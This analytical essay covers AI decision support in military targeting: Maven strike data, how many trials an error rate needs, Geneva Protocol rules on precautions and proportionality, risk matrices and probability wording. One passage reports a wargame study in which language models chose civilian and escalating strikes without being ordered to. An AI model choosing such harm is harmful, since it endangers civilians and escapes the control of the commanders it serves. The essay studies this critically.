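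According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to cross-check them is eroding. If so, an error rate measured at the slower pace may not hold at the faster one.

The fair baseline for an AI-assisted strike is sometimes no strike, rather than a strike based on human analysis. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, recounts that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men. A third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost an arm, and said that his friends had been driving him home from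 work. The US military rejected his claim. Even if his account is true, Maven made no error by the usual measure, because it correctly detected a vehicle. Comparing its accuracy with an analyst's is also the wrong test, because without Maven nobody would have seen the vehicle.

Shabibi's article also compares US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017, using records from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the numbers. Airwars documented 64 alleged strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Had deaths per strike stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the increase in strikes, and 19 to the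 increase in deaths per strike.

These figures are poor evidence that Maven caused the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes no longer had to meet an earlier standard of near certainty. That change could explain both the extra strikes and the higher toll. The figures count against the claim that Maven visibly reduced civilian harm, but the change in rules could have masked an improvement.

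A better comparison would be between strikes with and without AI from the same period and under the same rules. The US military may not have the records for this comparison. In February 2024 it struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and CENTCOM's chief technology officer said that computer vision had helped to identify targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. When Airwars and *The Independent* asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had been used, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85.

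### How many trials a claim needs

Without good field records, the evidence has to come from trials, and showing that an error rate is low takes many of them. The earlier figure of about 300 mistake-free identifications for a 1% limit, at 95% confidence, is based on the chance that software with a true error rate of 1% would label 300 harmless objects without a mistake, which is 0.99^300, or about 5%. For a limit of 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 clean trials, since 0.999^3,000 is also about 5%. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible error rate after a clean run is three divided by the number of trials.

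Errors increase the number of trials testers need to support the same 1% limit, to about 475 with one error and about 630 with two.

It is harder still to show that AI is at least as good as people, as the British rule Globally At Least Equivalent requires, because both error rates are uncertain. If the AI and the analysts each have a true error rate of 2%, the army would need about 2,400 trials of each to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the AI's rate is no more than one percentage point higher. Testing both on the same objects can reduce that number. A small trial that finds "no significant difference" does not show that the AI is as good. If the analysts make one error in 50 trials and the AI makes three, the difference could easily be luck, but the AI could also have three times the analysts' error rate.

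This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and a fair sample of the work to come. Three thousand frames of video showing the same ten trucks are closer to ten trials than to 3,000. The mix of objects matters too. If 290 of the 300 harmless objects are sheds in open country and ten are clinics, a run with no errors supports the 1% limit only for that mixture. For clinics alone, ten error-free trials can't rule out an error rate of 26%, so testers who care most about clinics have to test a lot of them.

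Software that did well in development can fail in real conditions. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right only about 25% of the time in such conditions, while reporting 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed the training data and called the system "confidently wrong", according to Air Force Times. More trials of the kind it had already passed would not have exposed the fault.

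An enemy can also change the conditions a system faces. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told the same outlet that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets on the front because the rest are camouflaged, though it works well in large offensives against targets in the open. An army that learns what a detector misses has good reason to exploit it, so an error rate from earlier trials may not hold once the enemy has adapted.

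### Plans and forecasts

Trials like these are possible because whether a tank is under the net has a right answer. Pfaff (2026) argues in *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, that reliability is a reasonable standard for software that classifies vehicles but a poor one for software that proposes plans or predicts what an enemy intends. A plan has no right answer to check it against, since one that failed may still have been the best available, and one that succeeded may have rested on a meaningless pattern in the data. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which don't.

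Pfaff would judge commanders, staff and software as one system, by how well it fits its surroundings. In every cycle of decisions, staff would ask whether the system picks up the relevant facts and presents them clearly, whether its explanations are plausible in this setting, and whether it revises them in response to feedback. These questions are sensible, but the commentary gives no scale or pass mark for them, so the answers can't show that a staff with AI plans better than the same staff without it.

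An army could still make that comparison by giving the same scenario to two staffs, one with AI and one without, and asking experienced officers to rate the plans without knowing which staff wrote which. It could also have a skilled opposing team play against both. It would need many scenarios, because luck often determines who wins a single game, and the officers' ratings would still be opinions.

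Pfaff groups predictions with plans, which seems too pessimistic. If software gives a convoy a 70% chance of crossing a bridge by noon, an observer can check whether it crossed in time. Over several hundred forecasts, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen, and intelligence officers can forecast the same events to provide a baseline. Scoring fails when the forecast changes the outcome, as when the commander reads it and bombs the bridge, or when the forecast is too vague to score, such as "the enemy intends to escalate".

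Another approach is to count the choices that an acceptable plan should not contain, without deciding which plan is best. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) did this with three language models. Each model played 30 simulated air conflicts, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In every run, one model controlled all six countries for 14 turns, and each country could take up to three actions a turn from a menu of 30. The menu included five strikes on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both armies and civilians, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian strike an expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three real attacks. These numbers ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

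| Model | Runs with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The strikes also grew more harmful as the runs went on, with the average expected toll of a dual-use or civilian strike rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Testing a model with one question at a time would not reveal this increase. Other researchers have tested whether models refuse openly unlawful orders, but Drinkall argues that refusals are not enough, because a model may refuse such an order and still make increasingly harmful choices over a long crisis.

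The results show that these models could choose plainly labelled civilian targets without being ordered to, but are much less useful for estimating how often a planning tool would suggest one. As Drinkall acknowledges, a menu on which half the actions are strikes may itself encourage aggression. The models were also playing governments, some with ambitions to change the international order, rather than advising a commander under rules of engagement. All three are well behind the models available in late 2026. The sample of 30 runs is also small. Gemini-2.5 chose a civilian target in 5 of its 30 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 35%. Even a model that never chose one in 30 runs could have a true rate of nearly 10%.

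Drinkall also used no human players, and suggests that future work compare the models' targeting decisions with people's. The results are hard to interpret without that comparison. If officers given the same roles and the same menu bombed a civilian target in a third of their runs, GPT-4o would look ordinary and the game's design would look suspect, but if they never did, all three models would look dangerous.

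A wargame with human experts would supply this baseline, but it would measure how closely a model's choices match those of the experts, who could all be wrong. This comparison is most informative when nearly all the experts agree, as they presumably would about bombing a refugee camp. If they split evenly over whether to strike a railway station used by both troops and commuters, a model's choice either way cannot be counted as an error.

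## Which comparisons do the laws of war require, and which trade-offs do they rule out?

In the calculations so far, a commander could give any weight to a wrong identification. The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, limit that choice, and some of them require attackers to compare options. The central treaty is *Additional Protocol I* (1977), which supplements the Geneva Conventions.

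### The rules on attacks

| Rule | What the attacker must compare | Can a military benefit outweigh the harm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52): attack only fighters and military objectives | Nothing | No |
| Precautions (Article 57(2)): do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm | This attack with other ways of checking or carrying it out | Only by making a precaution unfeasible |
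| Choice of objective (Article 57(3)): pick the target that endangers civilians least | This target with others that offer a similar advantage | Only if the safer target offers too little |
| Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57): do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive | The harm and the advantage expected from the same attack | Yes, unless the harm is excessive |

Suppose a rocket launcher stands beside an apartment block. Planners expect that either a large or a small bomb would destroy it with equal certainty, but that the large bomb would kill four civilians and the small one would kill one. If the launcher is about to fire on a town, four deaths may not be excessive, so the large bomb could pass the proportionality test. Article 57 still forbids using it, because the small bomb would achieve the same result with less harm. If a second launcher of similar value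 stands in an empty field, and the attacker needs to destroy only one, the attacker must choose the one in the field. If the block turns out to have no launcher near it, the families inside are not a lawful target, whatever the military benefit of attacking them.

Proportionality differs most from the comparisons in the earlier sections because it doesn't compare an attack with an alternative. There is also no accepted number of civilian deaths that counts as excessive. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, explain that lawyers assess an attack by what the attacker reasonably expected. If five deaths would not have been excessive, an attacker who expected five and unforeseeably caused 15 has not broken the rule. Destroying a command post is worth more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat, so five deaths that would be acceptable in the first month may be excessive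 in the last. Software can estimate the deaths, but the military advantage depends on how the war is going.

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the treaty, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. The treaty therefore did not bind the United States or Iran in the 2026 campaign, but customary law did, because it binds states whether or not they join a treaty. Schmitt and Thurnher treat Article 57 as a statement of customary law, and the United States accepts much of the treaty as customary law.

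The main American exception is Article 57(3). Just Security's *The Updated DoD Law of War Manual* explains that the Pentagon does not regard this rule as customary law and applies a narrower one, "provided that all other factors are equal". A common teaching example is a railway that an attacker can disable by bombing a station in a town or by cutting the lines outside it. Suppose cutting the lines takes two extra flights. The treaty rule still applies because the military advantage is similar, so the attacker should cut the lines. Under the Pentagon's rule, the options are no longer equal, and the attacker may bomb the station if that attack is otherwise lawful. Options are hardly ever equal in every respect, so the American rule will seldom apply.

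The same article defends the American position partly by arguing that examining every alternative target would overburden commanders and their staff. Just Security's *The Defense Department Stands Alone on Target Selection* calls the position "deeply troubling". Software that produces alternatives in seconds weakens the argument about burden, at least where it shows the right information. Maven shows time, distance and fuel, but a commander applying Article 57(3) would also need the expected civilian harm for each option.

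### How far the law limits the weights

No weighing of benefits against harms makes it lawful to attack people whom the commander knows to be civilians, but the law treats an honest mistake differently. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that the principle forbids making civilians the object of attack and attacking indiscriminately, and that critics misunderstand it when they say, as they often do, that autonomous weapons violate it because they can't reliably tell civilians from fighters. An error rate above zero doesn't by itself make software unlawful, any more than it makes analysts unlawful. But Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that relying on a system with an extremely high rate of wrong identifications, which its human operators fail to correct, may amount to an indiscriminate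 attack.

The treaty also requires attackers, when in doubt, to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a home, school or place of worship is not in military use. The U.S. Department of Defense described a similar legal duty in the 2023 update of its manual. Some doubt nearly always remains, so the rule needs a threshold. Schmitt and Thurnher set it at the amount of doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hesitate, given the value of the target, the danger to the attacker's own forces and the chance of another opportunity to attack.

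This sets a minimum for the weight in the earlier formula, because one wrong identification must count for more than one missed threat. A commander who thinks a missed threat is worse would strike people who are probably civilians, and no plausible reading of the presumption allows that. The law doesn't set an exact figure, such as 9 or 30 missed threats for each wrong identification. Schmitt and Thurnher would accept more doubt in heavy fighting than in a quiet area.

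The duty to take feasible precautions narrows the range further. Wolf reads "feasible" to mean that a precaution is compulsory if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay or escaped targets. The ICRC, the Red Cross organisation that promotes the laws of war, notes that the word's meaning is still controversial. Wolf's reading has the advantage that commanders can apply it to numbers, such as those given earlier for the AI with a quick human check.

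| Precaution | Wrong identifications avoided | Extra threats missed | Compulsory if one wrong identification is worse than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold fire on the five doubtful candidates | 2 | 3 | 1.5 missed threats |
| Give analysts time to review the AI's output fully | 1 | 4 | 4 missed threats |
| Use the slower human review instead of the AI | 1 | 16 | 16 missed threats |

Almost any commander who takes the presumption seriously must hold fire in the five doubtful cases, and most would have to allow the full review. The law leaves the last choice open, because reasonable commanders could set the weight above or below 16.

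On this reading, a precaution can be compulsory for an error-prone system but optional for a more accurate one. Wolf imagines a change that halves the rate of wrong identifications but takes longer and needs more computing. If 20 of every 100 proposed targets are wrong, the change prevents ten errors, but if only one is wrong, the same extra time and computing prevent half an error on average. This comparison requires knowing the error rate, and Wolf lists measuring it as the first precaution to take for systems that infer who is a fighter from indirect signs.

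Commanders can't make a precaution unfeasible by choosing to hurry. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that deliberately shortening the time for verification does not excuse failing to verify. For example, a headquarters that sets itself a target of 1,000 decisions an hour can't claim that a two-minute check would have taken too long. It would have a better excuse if an enemy launcher were preparing to fire, because it did not choose that deadline.

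Care at one stage of an attack doesn't make up for carelessness at another. Wolf describes an air force that gathers good evidence that a factory is a military objective, then orders its pilots to attack from a great height for their own safety. At that height, the pilots can't distinguish it from similar civilian factories, and they bomb the wrong ones. Sari (2026), an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, writes about autonomous weapons and argues that the duty to verify a target continues until someone or something has identified the actual person or object under attack. By that reasoning, approving an entry on yesterday's target list does not fulfil the duty.

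Proportionality, by contrast, is more permissive than the expected-loss calculation. A strike fails the calculation as soon as the harm to bystanders exceeds the benefit, but the treaty forbids it only if the harm is excessive. A strike can therefore be lawful even if it is the worst option available. The U.S. *Department of Defense Report to Congress* on the 1991 Gulf War puts the limit at harm that would "clearly outweigh" the military gain, and allows commanders to weigh the two for each target or overall.

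### Must an army use a more accurate AI?

If tests show that software misidentifies fewer people than analysts do, is it lawful for a commander who has the software to leave it switched off? Lawyers debated a similar question about precision-guided bombs.

The case for a duty to use AI starts from the requirement to do everything feasible to verify a target. Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that attackers must use any extra means of identification that would measurably help and is militarily feasible, such as a drone sent ahead of an autonomous weapon to narrow down where enemy forces are. Detection software is another such means. They also argue that an autonomous weapon is unlawful where a human-controlled one would do less harm to civilians without reducing the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk. By the same reasoning, relying on people alone would be unlawful where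 AI would do less harm to civilians and meet the same two conditions.

This duty depends on which weapons are available. Schmitt and Thurnher compare a weapon only with other "readily available" systems, and they accept that a drone may be unavailable because it is needed against more valuable targets or could save more civilians elsewhere. A unit that lacks the software doesn't break Article 57 by working without it, so an army can avoid the duty by never buying the better tool. Schmitt and Thurnher see the same problem in a ban on autonomous weapons, which would let attackers lawfully use a more harmful weapon because the less harmful one no longer existed.

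It is hard to prove that software does better than people. Human Rights Watch argues that testers can only partly assess AI systems because the systems are opaque. A commander can't have a duty to prefer software based on figures like those published for Maven, which leave out how often it identifies the wrong thing. But uncertainty is no reason to assume that people are better. Wolf points out that AI won't necessarily make wrong identifications at a higher rate than a human method.

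Proof is even harder when the software recommends a plan. Simpson's *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* describes a 2016 match in the board game Go, in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled expert commentators but later proved decisive. AlphaGo had calculated a one-in-10,000 chance that a human would play it. Simpson expects military software to recommend similarly surprising plans, whose risks are obvious but whose benefits are hard to see. In Go the final score shows who was right, but a commander has to choose before the attack and answer for the result. It is difficult to see how Article 57 could oblige a commander to adopt a plan as the least harmful when nobody on the staff can explain why it would cause less harm.

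The comparison applies to a particular attack, so its result depends on the circumstances. ICRC (2026) notes that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians. A good record in those settings is weak evidence of how the weapons would perform in a city. The same software might be compulsory for finding vehicles in open desert but unsuitable in a town a few miles away.

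The duty is therefore plausible in a narrow set of cases, where a unit already has the software and tests in similar conditions show that it reduces wrong identifications without missing many real threats. Even then, the duty does not justify rushing, because by the same reasoning the unit must also review the software's output fully if it can. Blanchard and Bruun warn that people who rely too much on AI in legal assessments may come to approve its recommendations passively. The unit would then lose the human check that helped make the combination of person and software accurate.

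### Is doing better than people enough?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines in war need only be better than the people they replace. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and confusion, and if machines would kill fewer, insisting on human soldiers means more civilians die. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* adds prejudice and sadism to the human failings that supporters of this view hope to avoid. Schmitt and Thurnher also cite Arkin's point that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait until someone fires at it, or be sacrificed to reveal that a person is a combatant.

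That advantage mostly disappears when the AI gives advice. An analyst in a headquarters is tired and rushed but seldom under fire, so the case for decision support depends on measurements showing that it reduces errors. The baseline matters too, because software that performs better than a frightened 19-year-old soldier at a checkpoint may do worse than a targeting staff with time to think.

Some opponents of autonomous weapons judge them by their outcomes, as Arkin does, but expect those outcomes to be bad. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* describes the argument that banning these weapons would protect peace and security better than allowing them. For instance, if strikes became less deadly, governments might order so many more that total deaths rose. Governments often buy the technology in order to carry out more strikes, though they could adopt it without doing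 so.

Others object that killing someone on the basis of an algorithm's output, with no person considering whether that individual should die, violates human dignity even if fewer people die as a result. The Geneva Academy, a research centre on the laws of war, maintains that people must stay involved in algorithmic targeting to safeguard human dignity. One reply is that an artillery crew firing at a map reference doesn't consider individuals either. Another is that if a more accurate system is rejected for the sake of dignity, anyone it would have spared has a strong complaint against those who rejected it.

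With decision support, a person makes the decision, so how strong the dignity objection is depends on what that person does. Wolf discusses a report in *+972 Magazine* about Lavender, an Israeli system said to rate most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. According to the report, whose accuracy is disputed, the human operator checked only that a proposed target was male. This check would miss every man listed by mistake, though it might catch a woman. The target gets hardly more individual consideration than if a machine had acted alone, and the check would be just as objectionable if clerks had compiled the list by hand.

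The remaining objection is that a new weapon may protect soldiers by putting civilians at greater risk. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, observes that armed forces have always valued new weapons for reducing the danger to their own side. Suppose a new system cut soldiers' deaths in an operation from five to none and raised civilian deaths from two to three. Total deaths would fall from seven to three, but one more civilian would die to make the soldiers safer. The law permits some shifting of risk onto civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher think an attacker must accept extra danger to spare civilians only where a reasonable attacker would.

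Yet keeping troops out of danger also makes precautions easier to take. The pilots in Wolf's example flew high to protect themselves, but an aircraft with no crew can fly lower and spend longer looking. On Wolf's reading of "feasible", an army that has removed the danger to its own people must therefore take more care. The objection is strongest against an army that removes the danger but doesn't take that extra care.

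Risk can also shift between groups of civilians. Wolf gives the example of software trained on data in which most fighters belong to one ethnic group. The software may then flag civilians of that group as fighters. Compared with people, it could make fewer wrong identifications overall (eight instead of ten) but more among that group, the civilians most exposed (seven instead of five). An army could test for this by measuring errors separately for each group, and could refuse a system that makes any group worse off.

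### Matching expected harm to rank

The law leaves commanders wide discretion in weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so it matters who makes that judgement. In collateral damage estimation, a standard procedure in planning strikes, planners estimate how many civilians a strike will kill or injure. They consider the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics, what nearby buildings are made of and how likely civilians are to be inside. The higher the estimate, the more senior the officer who must approve the strike.

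In an invented example, a colonel might approve a strike if the estimate is below one civilian death, a general if it is from one to ten, and the defence secretary if it is higher. Schmitt and Thurnher stress that the estimate determines only who must approve the strike. A low estimate does not make a strike lawful, and whoever approves it must still weigh the harm against the military advantage.

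The procedure is a useful precedent for AI because it uses a technical estimate to determine who must approve a strike. But it mainly measures the harm from hitting the right target. If a database wrongly lists a family home as an empty weapons store, planners will count the neighbours and leave out the family. Suppose they expect 0.2 deaths among the neighbours, and there is a 5% chance that the store is really a home with eight people in it, all of whom the strike would kill. That chance adds 0.4 expected deaths, for a total of 0.6, so the estimate used to decide who approves the strike would omit two-thirds of the expected deaths. A version for AI-assisted targeting would have to include the chance that the identification is wrong.

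It would also have to add up small risks, because approving strikes one by one works less well when there are many. In the invented scheme, colonels could approve 300 strikes a day themselves if each carried 0.3 expected civilian deaths, for an expected total of 90 a day.

Approval levels are policy, so a government can lower them without changing the law. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets, according to more than a dozen current and former national security personnel. In 2025 the administration also ended a Pentagon programme to reduce civilian harm, which had called for real-time mapping of where civilians were, the kind of information these estimates depend on. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised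 Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that senior officers had advised Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to keep the programme and that the Pentagon may partly restore it.

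## How is risk put into words, numbers and ratings for a decision-maker?

After testing an AI system and its alternatives, a staff has to tell a commander what it found, usually in a few lines. A warning such as "The AI may be unreliable in poor conditions and should be used with caution" is too vague to help the commander much. "May" covers any chance above zero, "poor conditions" could mean snow or a camouflage net, and nobody could check afterwards whether the warning was right. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have several standard formats for describing risk more clearly, but most leave out information needed to compare the AI with the next best option.

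### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Assessors place each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour or score indicates how serious it is. The British government uses one for its National Risk Register, a public list of the emergencies the country might face. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials estimate the percentage chance of a reasonable worst case and convert that percentage to a score from 1 to 5. For malicious risks, such as terrorist attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability. This also gives a percentage, so attacks and accidents can appear on the same grid.

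The Joint Risk Analysis Methodology, a Joint Staff manual for US commanders, rates probability and consequence, and separates risk to the mission from risk to the force. Neither heading mentions civilians, so an assessor using the manual for targeting has to decide where to count civilian deaths caused by a wrong identification.

The main weakness of a matrix is that one cell can hold very different risks. A cell might cover probabilities of 1 to 10% and tolls of 10 to 100 deaths. A 1% chance of 10 deaths means 0.1 expected deaths, while a 10% chance of 100 deaths means 10. The second risk is a hundred times larger, but the matrix gives both the same colour.

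A risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, an 11% chance of 11 deaths (1.2 expected deaths) can fall one cell higher than a 9% chance of 90 deaths (8.1 expected deaths), even though the 9% risk has almost seven times as many expected deaths.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described both faults in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), and a worse one that arises when the more likely harms are milder. A simple matrix might divide probability at 50% and severity at 50 deaths. A risk below both lines rates "low", and a risk above only one rates "medium".

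| Risk | Chance | Deaths | Expected deaths | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | 35 | 14 | Low |
| B | 15% | 60 | 9 | Medium |
| C | 65% | 10 | 6.5 | Medium |

A commander who dealt with the medium risks first would start with the two smaller risks. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases because choosing at random would do better. Targeting probably fits this pattern, with frequent errors involving single vehicles and rare errors involving crowded buildings.

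Matrices are still useful for deciding which risks to study first. Filling one in makes a team list its risks and defend each rating to colleagues, and a commander can take in the result in a minute. For some risks, such as an enemy corrupting a database, nobody may have the data for anything finer than a band. The case for a matrix is much weaker once a trial has measured the error rates, because converting a measured rate into a band loses precision. The British method avoids some of this loss by estimating a percentage before assigning the score.

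### The Pentagon's scoring guide

The Department of Defense's *Defense AI Guide on Risk* applies a risk matrix to AI. The guide is voluntary, and the department presents its questions as a prompt for discussion rather than a test that a system must pass. Assessors sort risks into six categories (social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability). They rate each consequence as minor, modest, major or extreme, after defining those terms for the system. They rate probability as very unlikely (up to about 20%), unlikely (21 to 50%), likely (51 to 80%) or very likely (81% and above).

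Each combination of consequence and likelihood has a score. In the guide's example, an extreme consequence scores 12 when it is likely and 4 when it is very unlikely, which suggests that the score is the product of two ranks from 1 to 4. Assessors score each risk, choose a safeguard, and score it again to get the residual risk. They then add up the scores in each category and compare the totals with limits the decision-maker has set. If the system exceeds the limits, the decision to field it should go to a higher level.

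The lowest probability band is too wide for targeting. Software that wrongly identifies one harmless object in five gets the same score as software that wrongly identifies one in a thousand. The score also depends on whether the assessor considers one strike or a whole day of strikes. Suppose 1% of strikes hit a wrongly identified target, and the assessor rates such a strike as extreme. For one strike, the error is very unlikely and the score is 4. But at 340 targets a day, the average in the Iran campaign, the chance of at least one such error in a day is about 97% (1 − 0.99^340, if errors are independent). That is very likely, so by the same pattern the score would be 16.

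Adding scores also means that a team can get under a limit by describing its risks more broadly. If it lists "mislabels a truck" and "mislabels a building" separately, at 4 points each, they add 8 points to the category, but a single entry for "mislabels an object" may add only 4.

The guide accounts for the danger that a fault in one system can spread to another, which is easy to miss when assessors look at one system at a time. Assessors estimate how strongly the second system depends on the first, as a percentage, and add that share of the first system's score to the second's. In the guide's example, a system with a 30% dependency on another whose social score is 7 has 2.1 points added to its own score. Counting faults that spread is sensible, but a figure like 2.1 looks far more precise than the rough ratings behind it.

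Under one of the guide's sample rules, a system is acceptable if every risk scores below 6, each category totals less than 30, and there is "zero risk of human and environmental harm". Neither a targeting system nor the analysts it replaced could meet the last condition. The method covers only the AI, so a fair comparison requires scoring the existing process in the same way.

### Standard words for probability

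Intelligence agencies usually express likelihood in words, and many have fixed what the words mean. The American scale comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. The British scale, the Probability Yardstick, appears in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for the British government's analysts.

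| US term | US band | UK term | UK band (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40 to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
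| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95 to under 100% |

The US and UK scales for expressing probabilities in words mostly match, but a 42% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the UK one. The Pentagon's AI guide has its own bands, under which both a 42% chance and a 50% chance are "unlikely".

PHIA says a fixed scale lets readers understand a judgement as the analyst meant it and stops analysts from hiding behind sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen". It prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements aren't based on quantitative data, so a figure like 55% would look too precise. That is a fair argument about a foreign leader's intentions, but it doesn't apply to an error rate from a trial, which is already quantitative. An assessor can show how imprecise the error rate is by giving a range.

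Words such as "remote" also describe single events better than repeated ones. At 340 targets a day, an error rate of 0.2% means about five errors a week and a rate of 2% means nearly 50, yet both rates are "remote".

The bands can be too wide to guide even a single strike. In the earlier example, an officer who considered one wrong identification as bad as nine missed threats needed to be 90% sure before striking. "Very likely" on the American scale runs from 80 to 95%, so the officer can't tell from the phrase whether to strike. If the officer considered one wrong identification as bad as 56 missed threats, the threshold would be about 98%, and "almost certain" wouldn't settle the question either.

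The simplest remedy is to print the numerical range beside the phrase. In experiments in 24 countries, readers agreed more about what a phrase meant when its range was printed next to it.

### Likelihood, confidence and the software's score

Both countries also ask analysts to state their confidence in a judgement, which is different from its likelihood. PHIA defines analytical confidence as the "soundness and stability of the foundations" of the estimate. Analysts rate it high, moderate or low after considering the information they have, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where they can, what would reduce it.

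Suppose two reports each put the chance that a building is a command post at 92%. The first rests on a week of drone video and several intercepted calls, and one more drone pass would hardly change it. The second rests on a single informant. In six cases out of seven another pass would raise the probability to 99%, and in the seventh it would lower it to 50%. (These average out at 92%.)

If a wrong identification is nine times as bad as a missed threat, striking immediately has an expected loss of 0.08 × 9 = 0.72 in both cases. For the second building, the officer could order the pass, then strike if the likelihood rose to 99% and hold fire if it fell to 50%. That would reduce the expected loss to 6/7 × 0.09 + 1/7 × 0.5, or about 0.15, if the target stayed where it was. For the first building, the pass would change nothing. The officer can therefore use likelihood to decide whether to strike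 on the present evidence, and confidence to help judge whether more evidence is worth getting.

Readers easily confuse likelihood with confidence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" contains both, and a hurried reader may remember only "high" and "attack". The National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, reports that senior readers' questions showed they were confused when assessments put both in the same sentence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) forbids combining them in this way.

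AI adds a third meaning of "confidence". Detection software often gives each object a score between 0 and 1, and an interface may display 0.9 as "90% confidence". The score reflects how strongly the image matches the patterns the software learned in training. It can be read as a likelihood only if someone has checked it against results and found that about 90% of the objects scored 0.9 were labelled correctly. The US Air Force's experimental targeting system would have failed that check, because its reported confidence far exceeded its accuracy.

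To calibrate the scores, testers run the software on objects whose identity they know, group the results by score, and count how many in each group the software labelled correctly. If only 70% of the objects it labelled as launchers with a score of 0.9 are launchers, the display should show 70%.

This correction holds only where the mix of objects is similar. Suppose testers calibrated a score of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of a threat, in a trial where 80 of 100 candidates were real threats. In that trial, the score raised the odds of a threat from 4:1 to 9:1, a factor of 2.25. In a district where only 20 of 100 candidates are threats, the odds start at 1:4. If the software scores threats and harmless objects as it did in the trial, the same score raises the odds to 2.25:4, or a probability of 36%. An officer who read the display as 90% would strike a target that was more likely than not to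 be harmless.

Even a well-calibrated score doesn't measure confidence in the evidence. It won't fall because the picture is three weeks old, unless the designers built the software to account for its age. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, the British systems engineers Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) ask how a system handles inputs of differing reliability and how it reports confidence in its output. Statistical methods exist for both, but the engineers write that AI systems routinely lack them.

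### Do numbers help?

In survey experiments with hypothetical decisions, national security professionals who read the chances as numbers were less willing to support risky actions, and more interested in gathering further information, than those who read them in words. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser reported these experiments in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). They were testing the common objection that numbers make a guess look like a measurement and so encourage rash decisions.

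The experiments also found that using numbers made participants more overconfident when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, especially participants who were poor at the task.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) later measured overconfidence on a much larger scale, using 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They were attending four institutions, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College, and in most cohorts more than 90% took part. Each person estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most statements concerned current facts, so Friedman could score those answers at once, but some were forecasts.

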